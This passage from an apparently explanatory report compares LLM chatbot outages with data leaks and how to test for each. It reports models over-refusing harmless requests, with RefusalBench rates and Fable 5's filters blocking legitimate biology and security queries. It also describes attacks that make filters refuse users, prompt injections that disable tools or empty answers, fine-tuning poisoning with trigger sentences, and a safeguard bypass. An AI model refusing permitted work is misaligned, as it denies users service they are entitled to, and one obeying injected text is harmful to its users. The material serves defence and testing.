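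A model on the shop's own computers would keep working if every outside provider failed, and Notebookcheck recommends this as a more dependable backup. But the shop would have to maintain it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and traced the main difficulties to the surrounding software, configuration and deployment rather than flaws in the models. The shop should therefore regularly send ordinary questions to its backup and check the answers, so that it can find wrong settings before an outage.

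## A running service that does not answer: refusals, disabled functions and withdrawals

Ana asks a lamp shop's chatbot how to kill all the lights in her house with one switch. The word "kill" triggers the shop's safety filter, and a second later she gets a polite refusal. The servers are working and the monitoring software records a successful response, but Ana still doesn't know which switch to buy.

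Availability requires a timely answer, and Ana got one. Whether she could also use the service as she was entitled to depends on what the shop had promised. The remedy depends on whether a fault, an attack or a policy caused the refusal.

### Harmless questions that a filter blocks

Many filters give each request a danger score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because dangerous requests are rare, most blocked requests can be harmless. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 100 harmless requests.

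In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured wrongful refusals in biology. They gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design and sent each request five times. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task for different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that was a toxin or came from an organism under the strictest controls. On average, the models refused 20% of the requests about human proteins, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

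| Model | Refused, human proteins | Refused, most dangerous group | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |

A model that refused every request in the most dangerous group and no others would have a difference of 100. Kimi K2.6 refused almost every request and Llama 3.3 almost none, so neither separated the groups. The version before Claude Opus 4.7 had already refused every request in the dangerous group, and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as that version.

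The difference is an imperfect measure of good judgment, because even the most dangerous group described legitimate research, so some of those refusals may have been wrong too. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. The test covers only protein design, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots refuse harmless questions about other subjects, such as lamps.

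Refusals do more damage when software uses a model for several steps in a row, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If each of five steps had an independent one-in-three chance of refusal, only about 13% of jobs would finish.

### When wrongful refusal is a policy

Some providers block harmless requests on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, filters checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, including justified interventions.

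Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. This "safety margin" reduces the chance that a dangerous request gets through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

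Customers complained within a day that the model was refusing harmless questions (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). Although the filter diverted under 5% of sessions on average, some customers could have had a much worse experience. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the filter diverted only those, the average would be 4%, but a student who asked only about biology would never get an answer from Fable 5.

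On 7 August, Anthropic changed the biology filter, and diversions fell by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Anthropic gives no starting number of wrongful blocks, so neither figure shows how many remain.

A diverted user still gets a prompt answer from a capable model. Anthropic had also announced the restrictions, so it hadn't promised Fable 5's help with most biology. The biology student has reason to be disappointed but has a weak case for calling the diversion an outage. Ana's case is stronger, because the shop offers advice on lighting and had no reason to withhold it.

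### Making a filter refuse other people's requests

Hostile text can slow a filter down, as Zhou and colleagues found, but it can also shut out users by making the filter wrongly reject their questions. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested the second attack in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. They assumed that the attacker could secretly add a short text to the template that a victim's program sends with every question. The filter checks the question and the added text together and rejects both.

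To find such a text, their software started with an openly dangerous request and repeatedly replaced or removed words. It kept versions that still triggered the filter but were shorter and looked less dangerous. The final texts were often about 30 characters long. The researchers tested them on general questions, programming, mathematics and other tasks, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Filter or model | Attacker's access | Harmless requests refused |
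|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Full access to the weights | 81.8–98.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answers only | 51.3–86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Answers only | 15.5–52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Answers only | 12.0–15.5% |

The ranges reflect different settings, such as whether the added text came before or after the question. The attack had to be tailored to its target. Texts developed against Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues say GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons step by step, but they didn't test this explanation. Unlike later models, GPT-4o doesn't routinely reason at length before answering.

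The attacker can also corrupt the model itself by adding bad examples to its fine-tuning data. Twenty such examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 77.8% of harmless requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence. The same method made GPT-4o refuse 12.5%.

Two existing defences reduced the attack's success but left the filter catching fewer than 30% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack.

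The attacker's main obstacle is getting the text into other people's requests. Someone who can change files on a victim's computer could disable the program instead, although a stream of refusals is harder to recognize as sabotage. A shop's chatbot might offer an easier route if its filter also checks product reviews. One planted review could then block every question that causes the software to fetch it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this route, so their rates don't show how well it would work.

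### Disabled functions and empty answers

An attacker can also leave the filter alone and use indirect prompt injection on the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues list several such methods as attacks on availability, all of which researchers have demonstrated:

- The hidden text tells the model that it may not use a function, such as web search. The chatbot still talks, but it can't look anything up.
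- The hidden text tells the model to replace letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets. A person may not notice, but the next program can't find an order number that contains the wrong characters.
- The hidden text makes the model begin its sentences with a marker that signals the end of the text. The software stops there, and the user gets an empty answer.

In all three cases, an attacker withheld something the user was entitled to. An empty answer is easy to detect, but a disabled search may produce what looks like an ordinary reply that the chatbot couldn't find the parcel.

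Vassilev and colleagues describe the result of an availability attack broadly, giving as an example "failure to generate helpful outputs", which taken literally would include many poor answers. They classify attacks that make a model hide certain sources as integrity attacks. Disabling the whole search function would therefore be an availability attack, while hiding one search result would be an integrity attack. The distinction is reasonable, since a user who is missing one result still has a working search, although what it returns is misleading. But an attacker who hides nearly all the results has in practice disabled the search.

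### Cut-off answers and used-up quotas

Suppose the lamp shop limits answers to 150 tokens to protect its server from requests that take too much computation. Ana asks how to return a lamp, and the answer stops after the third of five steps, before giving the address. The limit is deliberate, but the shop did not intend to withhold the address. If Ana can ask the chatbot to continue, she loses a few seconds. If the limit also covers hidden reasoning, the model may use it up before writing any of the answer.

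Researchers don't always treat cut-off answers consistently. Weidener and colleagues put them in a "non-responsive" group with empty and irrelevant answers. In describing their method, they count this group as refusals, but in their main results they leave it out and count evasive answers as refusals instead. The choice makes little difference in this test, since adding the non-responsive group raises the refusal rate across all requests only from 30.2% to 31.5%.

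A quota is a clearer case. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July, and had to buy credits after that. A subscriber who used up this half had received all the Fable 5 use that the plan included. The provider would be at fault if its software counted each request twice. If a thief used up the quota through the subscriber's account, the theft would also be a denial of service, because the limit would lock the subscriber out.

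### Withdrawing a whole model

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the data leak of 20 March, the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data, and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks, although ChatGPT's servers could have answered them throughout. It restored access after making changes.

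The US government caused a wider withdrawal in 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from the model and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models kept working.

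Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could do the same. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after about 18 days without it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirms the export controls and the model's return. Anthropic, which assessed the bypass as minor, had an obvious interest in saying so.

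Anthropic had promised subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, but they lost ten of those 14 days to the withdrawal. When the model returned, a new filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The suspension of Fable 5 hardly affected the 99.4% uptime that Anthropic reported for Claude's website over a 90-day period that included it. An 18-day outage of the whole site would have reduced the figure to 80% or less. Leaving the suspension out is defensible because customers could still use other models on the website, but the figure is useless to someone who needed that model.

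### A narrow and a broad definition

Under a narrow definition, a service is unavailable only when a response is missing or late. Software can measure this automatically, and two people with the same records should get nearly the same result. But a service whose filter refused every request within half a second would count as perfectly available.

A broad definition of denial of service also counts a response that fails to provide the promised function. It covers the blocked question and the disabled search, but somebody has to judge whether each answer provides that function. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, models refused 20% of requests about human proteins and gave incomplete or hedged answers to about another 18%. Counting those answers as failures along with the refusals would nearly double the failure rate, but some of the hedged answers may have been adequate.

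A stated service promise can limit the broad definition if it specifies functions, users, response times and exceptions. The lamp shop might promise that logged-in customers can track orders, get advice on its products and read the returns policy, normally within ten seconds. Refusing to track an order would then be an availability failure, while stating the wrong return period would still be only a wrong answer.

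| Case | Cause | Narrow definition | Judged by the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter refuses Ana's question about switches | Fault | Available | Failure, since the shop promised product advice |
| Planted text makes the filter refuse everyone | Attack | Available | Failure |
| Injected text disables search | Attack | Available | Failure if the service includes search |
| Injected text empties the answer | Attack | Failure if the monitor checks for text | Failure |
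| An answer stops at a length limit | Policy | Usually available | Failure if the limit was undisclosed and the user can't get the rest |
| A subscriber reaches a quota | Policy | Depends on whether a rejection counts as a response | No failure if the plan stated the quota |
| The government has Fable 5 withdrawn | Government order | Failure for that model | Disputed |

The last case is difficult because the order changed who was entitled to the model. Foreign customers had paid for it, but Anthropic could no longer lawfully provide it to them. They suffered an availability failure in the security sense if entitlement depends on the contract, but not if it depends on the law, however much the withdrawal harmed them. American customers were entitled to the model on either view and lost it because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign customers. For them, the suspension was an availability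 failure, even though the order left Anthropic little choice.

Vague promises also leave room for dispute. A provider that advertises a "helpful assistant" hasn't said which requests it will answer, and one that promises very little can refuse most requests without breaking a promise. Users may then reasonably rely on what the advertising led them to expect. If the button Ana clicked said "Ask us about lighting", the lamp shop couldn't excuse its refusal by pointing to a clause that lets the chatbot decline any question.

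## How tests for leaks differ from tests for availability

Before the lamp shop opens a new version of its chatbot to the public, it can test whether the chatbot meets the shop's stated promises. It needs separate tests for leaks and for availability. To find leaks, a tester checks answers one by one for information that shouldn't be there. To find out whether the chatbot will keep answering on a busy day, the tester measures how quickly thousands of answers arrive and mostly ignores what they contain.

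### Listing secrets and planting canaries

A tester looking for leaks first lists what is secret and who may see it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains that what a chatbot can leak depends on what it can access. Public benchmarks don't cover one shop's customer records, so the shop can't download a ready-made test. IMDA recommends measuring which types of data come out, how easily they come out, and whether the chatbot has become so cautious that it no longer helps.

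The tester then plants canaries, so that nobody has to risk real secrets to find a leak.

| Information | Who may see it | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, including the refund ceiling | The shop's developers | A random code among the instructions |
| Order records | The customer concerned and the order staff | An invented customer with her own phone number |
| Staff memo on returns fraud | The fraud team | A false statement, for example that the shop repairs brass lamps in Iceland |
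| Old chats used for fine-tuning | Nobody outside the shop | Invented chats, each with its own code |

Each canary should be unique, so that a tester who finds one in an answer knows where it came from. Real secrets often make poor markers. For example, a chatbot that mentions 15% may be revealing the confidential refund ceiling or only describing a sale.

*ContextLeak* (2025) uses three kinds of canary for data that a model reads at run time: random strings, rare words, and false facts such as "the sun rises in the west". A program can find a random string with a simple search. A false fact is harder to search for but survives translation and rewording. If the chatbot tells a customer in French that brass lamps go to Iceland for repair, it has almost certainly read the fraud memo. The shop should also use some realistic canaries, because a model may protect a phone number better than a meaningless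 code.

### Asking in many ways and checking the answers

OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends pairing each hostile request with a way to detect whether it succeeded, so that software can run the whole test. In one of its examples, the tester asks for John's phone number and searches the answer for any series of digits. That search would wrongly flag an order number and miss a phone number written out in words.

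A tester who knows the exact canary code can have software strip spaces and symbols from each answer before searching for the code, and also search for it reversed or in common encodings. The software can also translate foreign-language answers into English. A second model can then judge whether an answer paraphrases a protected instruction, and a person can check a sample of its verdicts.

The detector needs its own test. If it catches 80 of 100 answers that leak something in disguise, it will probably miss about a fifth of such leaks in the real test too.

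Testers should also vary their requests. OWASP suggests replacing words with synonyms and changing the encoding or formatting, since a filter may catch one version and miss another. It also warns that a model can refuse a request in the first turn and comply by the tenth. Because a model's answers vary, testers should repeat each request and report how often it succeeds instead of a single pass or fail.

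The chatbot under test should have the same model version, prompt, tools, permissions and filters as the public one. To test for indirect prompt injection, the tester should upload a planted document through the normal route. Pasting it into the prompt would skip the filters and the search that an attacker's document has to get through.

Finally, the test needs to include harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything will pass any leak test. Without them, the shop would only discover the problem when customers complained.

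### Permission checks with two accounts

To test permissions, the tester creates accounts for two invented customers, Mira and Tom, and puts a canary in Mira's order record. Logged in as Tom, the tester asks for Mira's order by name and by order number, then asks again while claiming to be her husband. The tester also logs in as Mira and asks for her own order, to check that the system doesn't block everyone.

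This could miss a fault, because the model might receive Mira's record but leave it out of its answer. OWASP therefore recommends bypassing the model and querying the search software directly with each user's credentials. If the search returns a passage that Tom is not allowed to see, the system has failed the test, even if the model would have omitted the passage from its answer. The tester should also send requests directly to the tools, since a rule that exists only in the system prompt may not stop an injected instruction.

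A permission test can be much more complete than a test of the model. If the shop has four kinds of user and six kinds of record, a program can check all 24 combinations. Each check should give the same result every time unless the software has a fault. The tester should repeat some checks after deleting a document or restricting access to it, because a copy may remain in the search index or a cache.

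A test that alternates between two accounts will miss some faults. To find one like the fault behind the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, the test program would have to run many accounts at once and cancel some requests partway through.

### Canaries in fine-tuning data

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that canaries in fine-tuning data are harder to interpret. In experiments at OpenAI, they planted invented customers with four-digit codes in training data, then tested whether the model associated each customer with the right code.

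They used a measure called exposure, which can detect memorization even when the model doesn't output the code. The software ranks all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model considers them. If the true code has rank r, then

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r.

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, the maximum. If the model has learned nothing, the true code typically ranks around 5,000th, which gives an exposure of 1.

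In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers and include the customer's code in every answer. In one version, the training input also contained the code, so the model could copy it. Median exposure stayed below 1.2, close to chance, even after each canary had appeared 64 times. In the other version, the input did not contain the code, so the model could produce it only by learning which code belonged to which customer. Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

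A tester who used only the first kind of canary might conclude that 64 repetitions are safe. The result also suggests that removing only the order records from the lamp shop's old chats before fine-tuning could backfire. If Ana's address stays in the chatbot's replies, the model can no longer copy it from the record, so it may memorize the address instead. The shop would have to remove the address from both places.

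Exposure also depended on when canaries appeared in training. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training), canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.68, compared with 13.29 for those that appeared eight times in the last fifth. With a learning rate that declined over time, the order reversed, with an exposure of 8.76 for early appearances and 1.32 for late ones. The presence of other canaries also affected exposure. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 on their own but reached the maximum when the training data also included canaries with more repetitions.

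The best kind of canary also depends on how the company fine-tunes its model. Many companies use LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) found that with a larger set of additional weights, the canaries that were memorized most were more random. A model fine-tuned with a small set may therefore fail to memorize a long random code but still memorize something simpler, such as a phone number.

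Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low extraction in one test is not enough evidence of low risk in another. They recommend testing with the codes visible, hidden and replaced by different ones, and reporting exposure as well as exact recovery. The shop may not be able to measure exposure on a rented model, because that requires the probabilities of all possible codes. The shop should plant the canaries in a trial version of the model, because they are hard to remove after training.

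### What a leak-free test proves

Suppose the tester sends the chatbot 3,000 requests and finds no leaks. If each attempt has a probability p of leaking and the attempts are independent, all 3,000 stay clean with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the true leak rate were higher than 0.1%, a test of 3,000 attempts would produce at least one leak more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be much lower than this bound, or even zero. A tester can estimate the bound quickly by dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts. Cooper and colleagues use a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, for their memorization rates. For 3,000 clean attempts, it gives a slightly higher bound of 0.12%.

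A leak rate of 0.1% is not reassuring if someone can keep trying. By the formula used earlier for extracting training text, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker's program could send 1,000 requests in an afternoon. To show that the chance of a leak across all 1,000 is at most 1%, the shop would need to bound the chance per request at about one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 test requests without a leak.

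The tester must also allow for leaks that the detector misses. If the detector catches 80% of leaks, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.125% (0.1% divided by 0.8).

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the requests the shop wants to draw conclusions about. Repeating one request 3,000 times shows only how the chatbot responds to that request. If the model always chooses the most probable token and nothing else changes, the repetitions count as a single attempt.

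Testing a few wordings many times can miss a leak that testing many wordings would find. Suppose 1% of possible wordings always produce a leak and the rest never do. A tester who picks 30 wordings at random and sends each 100 times makes 3,000 attempts but has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of missing the leak. With 3,000 different wordings sent once each, the tester would almost certainly find it.

An adaptive attacker uses each answer to choose the next request. If the chatbot says it can't discuss refund limits, the attacker learns that such limits exist and can ask about them indirectly. The attempts are no longer independent or similar to those on the tester's list. The chance of success may rise with every answer, so a bound based on average requests doesn't apply.

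Manu and colleagues compared methods of making the model Phi-3 write extremely long answers. An automated search that kept and modified its best prompts produced answers at least twice as long as the model's context window in 25.2% of trials. An attacker program trained by trial and error to reach a target length passed the same threshold in 64.3%. Both attacks targeted the same model, so each rate depends on the attack method as well as the model.

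Tests for leaks have the same problem. If the 160 refusals that Fairoze and colleagues recorded were independent attempts, they would put an upper bound of about 1.9% on the chance that a direct request succeeds. That bound does not apply to the indirect attack that succeeded against some of the same models.

The shop therefore needs two results. It can give a numerical bound for a defined set of requests, such as random samples from a large collection of known attacks. It should also hire a skilled attacker for a fixed time, say two days with 10,000 requests, and report what that person achieved. If the attacker fails, the shop knows only that one person failed within those limits, and it can't infer a probability for all attackers. OWASP also warns against dismissing a very harmful leak just because it seldom appeared in the test.

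### Measuring the service under load

An availability test starts with the load the shop expects. Its records might show that the chatbot received four requests a second at its busiest time last December, most of them short questions about deliveries. The shop also has to set time limits for answers, for example by promising the first token within two seconds and the complete answer within ten.

A program then imitates these customers while the tester records four measures:

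- time to first token, which tells how long a customer looks at an empty screen;
- the time that the slowest 1% of requests exceed, which engineers call the 99th percentile;
- the error rate, which should include empty answers as well as failed connections;
- goodput, the number of requests per second completed within the promised time.

The average response time can hide serious delays. If 980 of 1,000 requests take one second and the other 20 take 40 seconds, the average is only 1.78 seconds, but the slowest 1% all take 40 seconds.

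The tester next raises the load in steps until the service reaches saturation, the point at which it can't complete any more requests per second. This is called a stress test. The results might look like this invented example:

| Requests sent per second | 99th percentile of time to first token | Error rate | Completed per second | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 seconds | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.6 seconds | 0% | 8 | 8 |
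| 12 | 7 seconds | 1% | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 45 seconds | 25% | 12 | 2 |

At 16 requests per second, the servers complete as many answers as before, but most customers wait too long, which a test that counted only completed answers would miss. At 12 requests per second, goodput is still high, but the service misses the promised time to first token. The highest load that passed was 8 requests per second, twice last December's peak.

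Availability tests need realistic traffic. If every simulated customer sends the same question, the prompt cache makes the chatbot look faster than it is. A program that waits for each answer before sending the next question also gives misleading results, because it sends fewer questions when the servers slow down, while real customers keep arriving.

Real requests also come in bursts, which matter most when a service is near capacity. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues describe an attack that raised demand on a cloud service by a factor of 2.16. The 99th percentile of other users' response times rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on the pattern of request arrivals.

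In a load test, one stall can delay hundreds of requests, so a run with 100,000 requests doesn't provide 100,000 independent observations. The tester should repeat the whole run several times and compare the results.

### Adding expensive requests and switching off parts

A load test with ordinary questions doesn't show how the service copes with the computationally heavy requests described earlier. The tester should therefore run the same ordinary traffic twice, once alone and once with a few heavy requests added. These might include requests for very long answers, problems that need a lot of hidden reasoning, and the unusually large inputs that OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption gives as an example. Gu and colleagues recommend measuring the other users' delay and goodput.

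Their survey also rearranges the earlier formula for a request's total slowdown, 1 + f(A − 1), to estimate how expensive a request must be to miss a deadline. If T is the normal response time and D the deadline, the attack must make the stage with share f take more than

A = 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

times as long. If a normal answer takes two seconds, the deadline is ten seconds, and generating the answer takes 80% of the time, then A is 1 + (5 − 1) / 0.8, or 6. The tester should therefore include requests that make generation take more than six times as long. This calculation covers the hostile request's own response time. Other users may miss their deadlines sooner or later than that, depending on how full the servers are.

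Limits on length can hide the damage in such a test. If the shop cuts off every answer after ten seconds, no answer will miss the deadline, but some will stop before giving the customer the information. The tester should count cut-off and refused answers along with late ones. The tester should also measure how long the delays continue after the last resource-intensive request, since unfinished work may have piled up.

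In fault injection, the tester breaks parts of the service on purpose to check how well it recovers. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing*, part of a guide to AI security, lists several tools for such tests. JMeter and Gatling generate traffic, Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random, LitmusChaos causes faults in Kubernetes clusters, and Toxiproxy simulates slow or broken network connections.

At the lamp shop, the tester might disconnect the order database for 5 minutes. The chatbot should still answer questions about lamps and tell customers that it can't look up orders at the moment. The tester records when staff receive an alert, when the chatbot can look up orders again, and when response times return to normal. If the database comes back after 5 minutes but the queue takes another 12 to clear, customers have had 17 minutes of disrupted service.

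The tester can check the backup model in the same way, by blocking the connection to the model provider. The tester should also break a connection partway through a refund and check that the invented customer receives the money exactly once.

Availability tests need to run long enough and on a system of realistic size. When OpenAI tested the monitoring tool that later brought down ChatGPT in December 2024, the test cluster showed no problem. The tool put more load on larger clusters, and cached network addresses hid the damage for about 20 minutes.

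### Five things to report

Even careful availability tests are hard to compare if testers describe them differently. Gu and colleagues propose that every evaluation of a latency attack should report on five dimensions:

1. The threat model: how the attacker reaches the system, what the attacker knows, and how many requests the attacker can send. For the lamp shop, this could be an anonymous visitor who uses only the chat window and sends ten messages a minute.
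2. The cost metric: a measure of work that doesn't depend on the machine, such as the number of tokens generated, along with the time in seconds. The time means little to other testers unless they know the chip, batch size and serving software.
3. The amplification baseline: the ordinary request used for comparison. Ten times the cost of an easy question may be less than twice the cost of a hard one.
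4. The downstream impact: what happened to the service, for example how many customers missed the promised response time. A fivefold slowdown within the deadline does no harm, while a slowdown of 50% can be serious if it misses the deadline.
5. The interaction with defences: which limits and monitors were active. A simple limit on answer length may stop one attack completely and hardly affect another.

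According to Gu and colleagues, the most common gap in the research is that studies report either the cost of an attack or its impact, but not both.

### Comparing the two tests

| | Test for leaks | Test for availability |
|---|---|---|
| Unit observed | One answer, conversation or permission check | All requests during a test run |
| Meaning of one failure | The secret can get out | Often little, unless one request or fault stops the service for many users |
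| Scale needed | Usually one or two accounts, but many for faults that depend on timing | Realistic traffic on a system of realistic size |
| Danger of testing in production | Testers and logs may receive real customers' data | Customers may lose the service, and the bill may rise sharply |
| Pass rule | No serious leak found, with the attempts and the upper bound stated | An agreed share of requests answered in time at a stated load |
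| After a new model | Repeat all tests that involve the model's answers | Repeat, since speed and answer length may change |
| After a new prompt | Repeat the tests of the model's answers | Repeat if the prompt or typical answers become longer |
| After new hardware | Check for leaks through timing and shared caches | Repeat in full |

The two tests differ most in how much a single failure matters. If the chatbot gives Tom a real customer's address, the shop can't take it back, and 2,999 answers that leak nothing don't make up for it. If one answer in 3,000 arrives late, the shop may still have kept its promise to answer 99% of requests on time. A failure rate that is excellent for availability can therefore be unacceptable for leaks of order records.

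The rule has exceptions. A leak of the system prompt's rules about tone does no harm, so the shop can accept it. One request that crashes every server is a serious finding even if the tester sees the crash only once. OWASP lets the result of a security test depend on how bad the harm would be and how likely the attack is. IMDA likewise says that no single baseline can apply to all applications.

Leak tests and stress tests put a live system at risk in different ways. Using invented customers' records removes most of the danger from a leak test, although a successful attack might still reach real records. A stress test can cause the outage that the shop wants to prevent, and if the shop rents its model, the test also uses the provider's machines. Testing a full-sized copy of the system is safer but expensive. If the shop has to use the live system, it can run the test at a quiet hour and have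 it stop automatically when real customers' waiting times pass a set limit.

The shop also has to repeat its tests. A newer model may leak more than the one before it, as GPT-5.1 did after GPT-5 in the extraction tests described earlier. A longer system prompt takes up more space in the KV cache, so it can reduce how many conversations the servers can hold. A shop that rents its model may not know when the provider changes its hardware or software, so it should run a short version of both tests regularly, even when it has changed nothing itself.

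### What tools and guidance leave out

Much of the published guidance focuses more on leaks than on availability. OWASP names three main threats to test for in generative AI: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data, and unsafe handling of the model's output. The list omits resource exhaustion, although OWASP's *Input threats* includes it. The testing guide mentions tool errors, full context windows and oversized documents, but gives no procedure for a load test.

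OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* covers both kinds of failure. It has separate tests for leaks of sensitive data, the model's input, system prompts and training data, and for data theft while the system is running. Another test, listed under infrastructure, covers resource exhaustion.

Two free tools, Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, send large numbers of hostile prompts to a model and check its answers. In OWASP's September 2024 comparison of tools, both are marked as covering direct prompt injection, but none of the five tools for generative AI is marked as covering data disclosure or denial of service. Current versions may cover more, and a tool can still be useful for testing a threat it isn't marked for. For example, a tester can use a program that sends prompts and checks answers to search for the shop's canaries, but has to supply the canaries and the list of who may see what.

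Some newer scanners look for requests that take a lot of computation to answer. Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, a page of the company's documentation, describes a probe that tries to make an AI agent write excessively long answers or use too much computation. Such a probe can find a weakness in the agent, but the tester still has to measure whether other customers would notice.

Inference benchmarks such as MLPerf measure how many requests a machine can answer within fixed time limits, using standard models and data. They help a provider choose chips, but they don't include the shop's order database or its safety filter, and their requests aren't designed to exhaust the server.

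IMDA covers five risks, including data leakage but not availability, and says that its tests should complement standard performance testing. This division is reasonable, since load testing is an established discipline with good tools. But if the security team reads answers without measuring load, and the performance team measures load using only ordinary questions, nobody tests how a few resource-heavy requests affect other users. The shop can close this gap by giving the performance team the resource-heavy requests that its scanner found and having them include a few in each load test.

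## Why the two risks are kept apart, and where they meet

Security standards treat confidentiality and availability as separate properties, but one attack can damage both, and a measure that protects one can weaken the other. A business could put one employee in charge of protecting its chatbot's secrets and another in charge of keeping it running, or make one person responsible for everything that goes wrong with it.

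### The argument for separate classes

The case for treating leaks and outages as separate classes of risk rests on three premises:

1. They arise under different conditions. A leak needs a secret within the chatbot's reach and a path from there to someone not entitled to it. An outage needs more demand than the service can handle, or a broken component.
2. Nobody can recall a disclosed secret, while engineers can restore a service.
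3. A risk with its own conditions and its own kind of harm needs its own requirement, its own defences and someone responsible for it.

If the shop cuts the chatbot off from the order database, no customer can get Ana's address from that database through the chat, but the chatbot can still go down on a busy day. If the shop instead doubles the number of servers, the chatbot will cope with busy days but be just as likely to reveal Ana's address. The requirements differ too. For leaks, the shop might require that no customer ever sees another's order, and for outages, that 99% of answers arrive within ten seconds.

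The two failures also call for different monitoring. Gu and colleagues point out that a latency attack may leave the answers unchanged, often by design. Software that checks only answer quality may miss such an attack. A leak need not slow the chatbot down, so monitoring response times may not detect it.

The first premise leaves out one possible cause of outages, a decision to withhold the service. OpenAI withheld its service from Italian users in April 2023 even though its servers could have answered them, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order. Even if these cases count as outages, they don't weaken the argument much, because a decision to withhold a service is still nothing like the conditions for a leak.

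Heavy load can also contribute to a leak. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 followed a spike in cancelled requests, but the spike would not have exposed anyone's data without a faulty library. One event can contribute to both failures, but each failure requires different conditions.

### One technique, two failures

An instruction hidden in an email could make Ben's assistant leak messages by forwarding them to the attacker. It could also make the assistant carry out a time-consuming task before answering, so that Ben waits too long for a reply. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks of both kinds. Both exploit the same weakness and differ only in the wording of the instruction, so putting them in separate classes may seem artificial.

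The usual reply is that the classes group attacks by consequence rather than technique. That is why prompt injection appears under both availability and privacy in the NIST taxonomy. Of these two classes, prompt extraction appears only under privacy, and data poisoning only under availability.

The reply is sound, but it weakens the claim that each class needs its own defences, because keeping the attacker's email out of the assistant's search prevents both attacks. Separate defences matter once the instruction has got through. A ban on sending mail to unknown addresses stops the leak but has no effect on the delay. Limiting the work per answer shortens the delay, but forwarding an email takes so little work that the leak would still happen. If the company has two people in charge, one of them should still be responsible for both kinds of prompt injection, or each may assume that the other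 is dealing with it.

### Harm that can be undone

The second premise is true of secrets and services, but not always of the harm.

If someone extracts the password to the order database, the shop can change it within minutes, though staff still have to check whether anyone used it in the meantime. The shop can also change the refund ceiling if that leaks. But Ana can't change her medical history, and she would have to move to change her address. Outages can also do permanent harm, since someone might die if a chatbot that directs callers to emergency care is down for an hour.

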